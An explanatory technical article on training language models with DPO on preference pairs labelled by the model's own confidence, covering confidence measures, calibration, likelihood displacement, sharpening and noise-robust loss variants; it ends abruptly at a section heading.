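# Preference pairs built from a model's own confidence: what the optimizer learns

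## Preference pairs, preference optimizers and measures of confidence

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons. The model being trained, called the policy, typically writes two responses to a prompt. A labeller marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, and training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Developers apply it after a model can already continue text and follow instructions. The labeller is usually a person or a second model, but the label can also come from the policy's own confidence. In that case, the response to which the policy assigns higher confidence is marked as chosen. Nobody checks whether that response is better, and what the model learns from the comparison is an open question.

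### From pairs to a trained model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the steps:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $T$ is the response's length in tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens written before step $t$. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, the chosen response $y_w$ ($w$ for "winning") and the rejected response $y_l$ ($l$ for "losing").

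To learn from such pairs one needs some account of how preferences arise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

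The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a win probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The formula also can't represent the case where both answers are wrong, so it treats a pair of bad answers as a win for one of them.

The older training route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has two stages. Developers first train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. Then the policy writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximize

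$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting policy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy tends to drift into text that the reward model overrates. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, PPO clips each update so that the policy cannot move far from its previous version, and it needs a separate "critic" model to estimate the expected reward. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in another *Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that this approach requires four models in memory at once.

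Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two, the policy and the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalized objective above has a known best solution for any reward function:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, which makes it hopeless to compute in practice, but it depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains of the reward is a quantity that the policy and the reference model supply between them, the implicit reward of a response:

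$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss puts the implicit rewards of the two responses into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In these formulas, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set, and $\theta$ denotes the policy's adjustable parameters. The function $\sigma$ is the same as before, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\beta$ is a positive constant chosen by the developer. The difference $\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)$ is the reward margin.

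At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin grows to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

The loss has no term for where a label came from or how sure the labeller was, so it treats labels from the model's own confidence like any others. The label source and the optimizer can be chosen independently. For example, *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) used the same confidence ranking for both PPO (through a reward model) and DPO.

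### Why builders do without human choices

Researchers usually build preference pairs from a model's own confidence because human fact-checking is expensive. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports that professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one model-written biography, and that annotating 505 of them cost about 2,000 dollars. These figures come from *FActScore* (2023), which gives a cost of 4 dollars per text. Tian and colleagues instead ranked whole responses by the model's average confidence in each response's factual claims. Their training prompts covered 296 people, with ten biographies each, so human checking at the same rate would have cost nearly 12,000 dollars for one modest experiment.

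Ordinary preferences ("which reply is more helpful?") are cheaper to collect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the cost of a human preference at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten, and that of a preference from a frontier model at under a cent. Human labels can still be worth the price. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) priced a human sample at about 1.30 dollars and compared human and synthetic data at equal spending. Synthetic data led at small budgets, and human data later caught up on helpfulness but not on summarization.

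If AI judges are this cheap, the cost of human labour cannot be the only reason to use a model's own confidence. Another reason is that judges fail on hard problems. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) points to earlier evidence that models grade their own solutions to complex problems poorly, and to the risk that outside reward models break down on unfamiliar problems. Measuring confidence requires no second model, and some measures are by-products of writing the response.

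The textbook also gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while synthetic data is the reverse. For labels taken from a model's own confidence, the concern is bias. A model with a consistent misconception will mark it as chosen every time it comes up, so collecting more pairs does not average the error away.

### Measures of confidence

"Confidence" covers several different numbers, and they can rank the same two responses differently.

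The simplest measure of confidence is the sequence log-probability, $\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the logarithm of the product given earlier. It falls with almost every token added. Ten tokens at probability 0.9 each multiply to 0.35 and a hundred to 0.00003, though the model assigned the same probability at every step. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens $T$ gives the average log-probability. Its exponential is the length-normalized probability $\pi(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, and which is 0.9 in both cases. Normalizing doesn't remove the effect of wording. A biography can be phrased in many ways, and Tian and colleagues point out that stylistic choices strongly affect a passage's total probability, whatever its facts.

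Answer-token probability counts only the tokens of the final answer, which leaves out the wording of the rest of the response. To find those tokens, van Niekerk and colleagues append "So the answer is" to the response, let the model complete the phrase, and search the original text for that completion. The measure can miss mistakes in the reasoning, because the probability is conditional on the reasoning already written. After a derivation that ends in "5 + 13 =", the token 18 is close to certain even if 5 and 13 were the wrong numbers to add.

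Probability disparity also looks at the answer, but compares the most likely token with its nearest rival. With $M$ answer tokens, and $p_i^{(1)}$ and $p_i^{(2)}$ the highest and second-highest probabilities at position $i$,

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(p_i^{(1)} - p_i^{(2)}\right)$$

Disparity is the top token's probability minus the runner-up's, so 0.9 with a runner-up at 0.05 gives 0.85, and 0.4 with a runner-up at 0.35 gives 0.05. Van Niekerk and colleagues argue that a raw probability can look confident when the runner-up is almost as likely. Their example, 0.6 with a runner-up at 0.55, is impossible because the two add up to more than one, but the argument holds at lower values. A top token at 0.45 has a disparity of 0.01 if the runner-up is at 0.44, and near 0.45 if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many tokens. For very confident answers, the two measures are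 nearly equal. A top token at 0.95 has a disparity between 0.90 and 0.95.

Vote share is the fraction of sampled responses that give the same answer, and it does not use token probabilities. To compute it, the builder samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and extracts the final answer from each. Vote share captures uncertainty that arises in the reasoning, which answer-token probability does not. It requires generating $k$ responses instead of one, and it works only where a program can tell whether two answers are the same.

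Self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) introduce in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measures how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens lies from a uniform one, averaged over the response:

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V \cdot p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, $V$ the vocabulary size, and $p(j \mid x, y_{<i})$ the probability of vocabulary item $j$ at position $i$. With a toy vocabulary of four, the distribution (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) scores 0, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) scores 0.43, and (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) scores 2.08. The score at a given position doesn't depend on which token the model wrote at that position. On competition mathematics problems, Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty separated correct from incorrect responses better than a score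 based on average log-probability, which tended to favour responses containing no answer.

These measures all describe the writer's certainty about a response, whereas a judge's confidence concerns a comparison between responses. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) and *Trust or Escalate* (2024) both define it as the probability that the judge assigns to its own verdict. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small model on human preferences to score responses, then convert the difference $d$ between two scores into a confidence of $2(\sigma(d) - 0.5)$. This confidence is 0 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the difference grows. A difference of 2 gives 0.76.

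A judge's confidence in its preference is easy to confuse with a writer's confidence in its own answer, but the two fail differently. A judge can assign a 99% probability to one biography being better than another when both are full of false dates. A writer can assign a probability of 0.99 to the answer 18 after one chain of reasoning and 0.99 to the answer 24 after another. A judge's verdict can also depend on the order of the responses. When Li and colleagues swapped the order in 1,850 pairs, the judge they tested changed its verdict on 95 of them. Token probabilities computed separately for each response don't depend on order. The confidence gap is the chosen response's confidence minus the rejected response's, so it describes a pair, but it doesn't measure which response is better.

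### Calibration and discrimination

Whichever measure a builder picks, there are two separate ways for it to be good.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. The standard measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. If a model gives ten answers at confidence 0.9 and ten at 0.6, and six in each group are correct, the differences are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15.

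Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and it is usually measured by AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Suppose two correct answers have confidences 0.9 and 0.7, and two incorrect ones have 0.8 and 0.4. The correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Adding 0.05 to all four confidences changes calibration but not AUROC. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the reverse example of a model that has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because it reports 0.6 for every answer and is right 60% of the time.

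A preference label uses only the ranking of two responses, so the share of correct labels depends on discrimination. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. If AUROC were also in that range within each prompt, 15 to 30% of pairs with one correct and one incorrect response would have the wrong label. It may well not be, because researchers usually compute AUROC across many questions, while a preference pair compares two responses to the same question. A measure that gives 0.9 to every response on easy problems and 0.3 to every response on hard ones could have an AUROC near 1 but could not rank the responses in any pair.

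Calibration matters more as an outcome, since training may damage it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that instruction tuning and RLHF already worsen calibration, even when accuracy improves. If ECE rises after training on confidence-built pairs, that is therefore weak evidence against the confidence labels unless ECE does not rise under the same training with other labels.

### Eight samples of one arithmetic problem

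Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem eight times. Five responses end in 18, two in 20 and one in 24, so the vote shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. Prasad and colleagues, who also draw eight samples for their mathematics problems, choose a response with the most common answer and reject one with the least common answer, provided the most common answer has enough votes (at least half, in their first round of training). Here the chosen response ends in 18 and the rejected one in 24, with a confidence gap of 0.5. Prasad and colleagues multiply the pair's loss by this gap, so pairs from more lopsided votes count for more.

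Suppose the training works as intended on this problem, and all the probability of answering 24 moves to 18. The model now answers 18 75% of the time and 20 the other 25%.

If the correct answer is 18, the label was right and the chance that a single response is correct has risen from 0.625 to 0.75. The majority answer is 18 both before and after training, so anyone who already took a majority vote among samples gains nothing on this problem.

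If the correct answer is 20, both responses in the pair are wrong, and the label is noise because the chosen response is no better than the rejected one. At best, accuracy stays at 0.25 while the vote share of 18, a wrong answer, rises to 0.75. Accuracy could also fall, because the DPO loss for this pair has no term that stops 18 from taking probability from 20. A builder with an answer key would have chosen a response ending in 20, and *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) does use known answers in this way before it uses confidence. Without the key, the builder can't tell the two cases apart when labelling the pair.

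Vote-based labeling relies on wrong answers differing from one another. Prasad and colleagues argue that a model's mistakes are often random and so seldom produce the same wrong number repeatedly. This is true of arithmetic slips, but a model that misreads a question would be expected to repeat the same wrong answer, perhaps five times out of eight.

### What the pairs might teach

One possibility is that the optimizer learns correctness. Training on many such pairs might strengthen whatever steps lead to right answers, so that the model solves new problems, including some where its majority answer used to be wrong. The trained model could outperform a simple vote among the old model's samples only by solving problems of this last kind.

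Another is sharpening, which *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines as tilting a model towards the responses it is already more certain of. Sharpening makes the model's most likely answers more frequent, whether they are right or wrong. It can raise accuracy when they are right, as in the example when the truth is 18. Self-training without preference pairs can have a similar effect. Over five rounds in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), accuracy went from 0.573 to 0.567 and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704, while confidence rose.

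The remaining candidate is spurious features, which predict the label without making a response better. In the pair (18, 24), each number stands for a whole text. If the chosen response, ending in 18, is four lines long and the rejected one, ending in 24, fills a page, the policy can lower its loss by writing less, without improving its arithmetic. Xiao and colleagues list length and style among the shortcuts that models exploit under both RLHF and DPO. Confidence measures can also introduce the length shortcut. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined 8,000 chains of mathematical reasoning and a score that takes the lowest average confidence over any stretch of 2,048 tokens. The score fell as chains grew longer, even within a single chain. Pairs ranked by such a score would repeatedly mark shorter reasoning as chosen, and a policy trained on them could learn to write less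 without getting better at mathematics.

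## What the training loss does with a confidence label

A confidence label determines only which of two responses takes the place of $y_w$ in the DPO loss. A pair with confidences of 0.95 and 0.20 has the same starting loss as a pair with 0.51 and 0.50, unless the builder weights pairs by their confidence gap, as Prasad and colleagues do. What training then does with the pair depends on the loss, and much of it can be worked out on paper.

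### The gradient of one pair

Write $m$ for the reward margin, $\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)$. The loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so $m$ changes only through the policy's two log-probabilities, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

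A training step moves the parameters against this gradient. One term in the bracket raises the chosen response's probability, the other lowers the rejected one's, and $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ scales both. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start, when every margin is 0. It falls to 0.05 at a margin of 3 and rises to 0.95 at a margin of −3, so a pair contributes little once the policy separates it well. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

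The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. Suppose both responses start at a probability of 0.10. In one run, the chosen response rises to 0.50 and the rejected one stays at 0.10. In another, the chosen response falls to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.01. The ratio is 5 to 1 in both runs, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is 0.62 in both. But in the second run, 0.14 of the probability has moved to responses outside the pair, and the loss does not control which ones.

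Whether a given loss means the policy ranks a pair correctly also depends on the reference model. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) calculated how low the loss must go before the policy makes the chosen response more probable than the rejected one. If the reference model makes the rejected response $e^c$ times as probable as the chosen one, the loss on that pair must fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. A log-probability difference of only 0.1 per token over 200 tokens gives $c = 20$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must then fall from 0.69 to 0.13. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preference pairs, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. Training mostly widened the margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

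When pairs are ranked by the reference model's own sequence log-probability, that model already gives the preferred response in every pair the higher probability before training begins. DPO then only has to widen the margins. Any gain in accuracy must come from how the wider margins affect other responses and other prompts.

### When the chosen response loses probability

In practice, the probabilities of both responses often fall, as in the second run above. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. They call it benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

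In their smallest experiment, they trained each model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When "No" was the chosen answer and "Never" the rejected one, OLMo-1B's probability for "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When "Yes" was chosen over "No", Llama-3-8B's probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

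A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its internal state, a long vector, with that token's own vector. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are alike, most of what they share cancels, and the difference can point towards a third token's vector. In a made-up example where the first number represents negation and the second emphasis, "No" is (1, 0.2), "Never" is (1, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, −0.5). If "No" is chosen over "Never", the difference is (0, −0.8), which means less emphasis. Moving the state in that direction changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" in proportion to −0.16, −0.8 and +0.4. "No" gains on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains on both.

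For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the internal states the model produces while reading each response. They trained on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, and the likelihood of the chosen responses fell further in sets with higher scores. Edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer. A confidence measure that falls with length would therefore tend to produce the kind of pairs most prone to displacement.

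Their largest experiment tried to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. It resembles how builders make confidence pairs, because the model itself wrote both responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals, so a reward model picked the chosen one. DPO lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized similarity score raised the rate instead. Adding a loss term that rewards the chosen response's own probability also raised it, but by less.

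Two chains of reasoning from one model often share most of their steps and differ in a late mistake, so the two responses in a confidence pair may well be this similar too. Such a pair can do harm even when it is labeled correctly.

Lowering the probability of one output in a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) moves most of the freed probability to whichever output was already the most likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. In the arithmetic problem, the answers 18, 20 and 24 have probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. Suppose we treat them as single outputs with independent scores and take one gradient step of size 1 to lower the probability of 24. The probabilities become 0.76, 0.21 and 0.03, so 18 gains and 20 loses even though the step targeted neither.

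If the responses were single tokens with independent scores, the half of the DPO gradient that raises the chosen response would cancel this side effect on 20's score. In long responses, the two halves are computed from different preceding text once the responses diverge, so the side effect is only partly cancelled. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, eight epochs of DPO lowered the log-likelihood of nearly every kind of response they tracked. The exception was the sequence made of the model's most likely token at each step, which rose from −113 to −63.

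Squeezing is strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that take images as well as text, also traces it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model was unlikely to produce. Ren and Sutherland used responses written by people or other models, which are improbable under the policy, whereas both responses in a confidence pair are sampled from the policy. That should make squeezing milder at first for confidence pairs. The difference may not last, because *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that training itself makes the rejected response improbable, so the effect grows as DPO goes on. A confidence label also marks the response the model was less sure of as rejected, so squeezing moves probability in the same direction as the label, towards what the model already favoured.

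Later work has mostly confirmed that displacement occurs but disagrees about how much it matters. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. Under a modified loss, which strengthens the pull towards the reference model when a chosen response falls, the figure was 4.21%. *ACPO* (2026), also on image-and-text models, reports that the chosen response's implicit reward rose briefly and then declined while the margin kept growing. The reward ended near +2, so the chosen responses were still more probable than at the start, which is a milder effect than displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

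Displacement is a worry for reasoning because few responses to a problem are correct, so probability taken from one correct response is unlikely to go to another. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point and lists several earlier studies in which DPO made mathematics and reasoning worse. The usual remedy is an extra loss term for the chosen response's own probability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that such a term largely stopped that probability from falling, but the model still lost ability on tasks outside the training set, so displacement can't be the only way DPO does damage. Lowering the probability of rejected responses may also have benefits. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the two halves of the DPO loss and found that, late in training, the rejected half shaped the model's behaviour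 on unfamiliar inputs. It suggests this may be part of why DPO generalizes better than plain imitation of the chosen responses.

### The optimum for a confidence reward is a sharper model

Displacement describes the path of training. The destination is easier to calculate if confidence serves directly as a reward, with the usual KL penalty for leaving the reference model. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is

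$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The derivation of DPO started from the known best policy for this objective, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. To see why it is the best, solve it for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which leaves

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

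Now let the reward be the reference model's own log-probability, $r(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. Then $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1/\beta}$, and

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

The best policy is the old one with every probability raised to a power and rescaled. That is pure sharpening. For three answers that start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Start | $\beta = 1$ (squared) | $\beta = 0.5$ (cubed) | $\beta = 0.1$ (11th power) |
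|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |

The calculation does not depend on which answer is correct. At $\beta = 0.5$, the model's accuracy on this question rises from 0.5 to 0.78 if the leading answer is right, and falls from 0.3 to 0.17 if the answer at 0.3 is right. The order of the answers never changes, because raising probabilities to a power keeps the larger ones larger.

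The table treats each answer as a single response, which hides a difference between the measures of confidence. If the reward is the log of the answer's share, the table still holds, because every wording of an answer gets the same reward. If the reward is the log-probability of the whole text, sharpening favours the answer with the most probable wording, which may not be the most common answer. Suppose a hundred differently worded solutions, each with probability 0.005, lead to answer A, and three solutions, each with probability 0.1, lead to answer B. A has a total probability of 0.5 and B has 0.3, so A wins a vote. Squaring the probability of each text gives A a weight of 0.0025 and B a weight of 0.03, which makes B twelve times as probable as A.

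Ranked pairs keep only the order of the scores, so the probability, its logarithm, its square root and any other increasing function of it produce identical labels. To preserve the reward, the labels would have to vary across copies of the same pair. If the reward is the log-probability, then under the Bradley-Terry formula a response with probability 0.5 beats one with probability 0.2 in $0.5/(0.5+0.2)$, or about 71%, of comparisons, so the builder would mark it as chosen in 71% of copies. In practice, builders mark it as chosen in every copy. The sharpening formula is therefore exact for a confidence reward, but for confidence-built pairs it gives only the direction of the change, not its size.

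### Labels that never disagree

What happens to the distance follows from a formula that Chen and colleagues derive for a policy that optimizes the DPO objective perfectly. If labellers prefer $y_w$ with frequency $\alpha$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.71$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio grows from 2.5 (0.5 to 0.2) to 15.6 (0.78 to 0.05 in the table). With $\alpha = 1$, the ratio is infinite for every $\beta$.

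Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) concluded in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO's regularization weakens as preferences become more deterministic. The constant $\beta$ is meant to keep the policy near the reference model, but no finite $\beta$ can offset an infinite reward difference. They were mainly concerned with small samples of human judgement. If people prefer one response 80% of the time but the dataset holds a single comparison, the observed frequency is 1, and the best policy on that data gives the other response zero probability.

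Human labels become less extreme with more data, but confidence labels stay deterministic however many pairs the builder collects, because repeating a fixed calculation gives the same result.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also explain why older RLHF suffers less from this. Its reward model tends to underfit, so it never outputs the infinite rewards that deterministic labels imply, and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. Their fix, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that has a finite target. For an isolated pair with a deterministic label, the log of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, measured relative to the reference model, settles at $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. With $\tau = 0.1$ that is 5, so the probability of the chosen response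 relative to the rejected one grows by a factor of about 148. But IPO fixes only this ratio. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects, both probabilities can still drift far from the reference model together, so IPO doesn't rule out displacement. Razin and colleagues observed displacement under IPO.

No real run reaches an infinite ratio. Developers stop early, and Chen and colleagues found that training ends far from the theoretical optimum. They also found that while the policy stayed near the reference model, its ranking of the pairs improved along with the rate at which a judge preferred its responses. As the policy moved further away, its ranking kept improving, but the judge preferred its responses less often. So with confidence labels, the number of training steps and the learning rate may limit sharpening more than $\beta$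 does.

### Noise that averages out

Most research on wrong labels assumes random flips. Each comparison has a true order, and with probability $\varepsilon$ the dataset records it backwards. If a pair appears many times under such noise, its average loss at margin $m$ is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The derivative is $\varepsilon - \sigma(-m)$. It is zero when $\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon$, which gives the best margin:

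$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The best margin is 1.39 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 0.41 at a flip rate of 0.4. Disagreement among the copies limits the margin without anyone having to estimate the noise.

In most datasets each pair appears only once, so no opposite label limits the margin. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, supplies that limit by using the formula above as the loss for every pair, as if each label came with a small share of its opposite. The developer picks the value of $\varepsilon$. This is label smoothing, an old technique from image classification. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) prove in *Would I Lie To You?* that a loss of the same form is convex and that the margin converges to $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$.

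Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that smoothing biases the loss: its average over noisy labels isn't the loss that clean labels would have given. Their robust DPO subtracts the flipped loss where conservative DPO adds it:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(a,b)$ is the ordinary DPO loss with $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected. The gradients of all three losses have the same bracket as before and differ only in the weight in front of it. A little algebra reduces the weights to $\sigma(-m)$ for plain DPO, $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$ for conservative DPO and $\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for robust DPO. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$:

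| Reward margin | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

Conservative DPO stops raising the margin at 1.39 and pulls it back if it overshoots. Robust DPO gives every pair more weight than plain DPO does and never stops raising the margin. This works with unreliable labels because the flipped copies of a pair also get more weight, in the opposite direction. At a margin of 1.39, a correct copy has a weight of 0.53 and a flipped copy has a weight of 1.13 the other way. With 80% correct copies, the net weight is $0.8 \times 0.53 - 0.2 \times 1.13$, or 0.20, the same as plain DPO would have on clean labels.

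For a simplified class of policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, but label flips at rate $\varepsilon$ multiply it by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.7 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 5 at 0.4. On film-review and dialogue data with added noise, robust DPO outperformed both plain and conservative DPO. The later paper *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces DPO-PRO, which models uncertainty about the preference frequency itself, and reports that it is more robust than existing DPO variants.

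### Noise that repeats

Errors in confidence labels cluster by question, which breaks the assumption behind these corrections. Suppose a dataset has ten questions with ten pairs each, every pair sets a right answer against a wrong one, and 20 of the 100 labels are wrong. If the errors are random, each question has about eight right labels and two wrong ones, so most labels are right on nearly every question. If the labels come from the model's confidence, the errors gather on the questions where the model is confidently mistaken. In the extreme case, eight questions have ten right labels and two have ten wrong ones. Adding pairs would correct for the random errors, but with confidence labels it would only repeat the same two mistakes.

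Conservative DPO at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ would bring every margin in the second dataset to 1.39, favouring the right answer on eight questions and the wrong one on the other two. This limits the damage from the two wrong preferences, but it limits learning from the eight correct ones equally. The limit is also loose, because the margin includes the factor $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.39 on a wrong preference still makes the odds of the wrong answer over the right one about a million times what they were under the reference model.

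Robust DPO does worse here than plain DPO because its larger weights depend on flipped copies to offset them, and the two bad questions have none. The weight towards the wrong answer never drops below 0.33.

Training loss, margins and validation loss would not reveal the problem either, since all three can look excellent on a dataset full of the model's own misconceptions. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out pairs. If the held-out labels also came from the model's confidence, this measures how predictable the labels are, not how often they are wrong. Methods that give uncertain pairs less weight have a similar limitation when the uncertainty comes from the same model, because the harmful pairs are those with high confidence.

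Some label errors do behave like random flips, and the corrections apply to them. Vote share depends on which responses the model happens to sample, so when two answers are nearly tied, a fresh set of eight samples can reverse the label. A vote threshold such as the one Prasad and colleagues use removes many of these near-ties, but it keeps the questions on which a large share of the samples give the same wrong answer.

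### A test against majority voting

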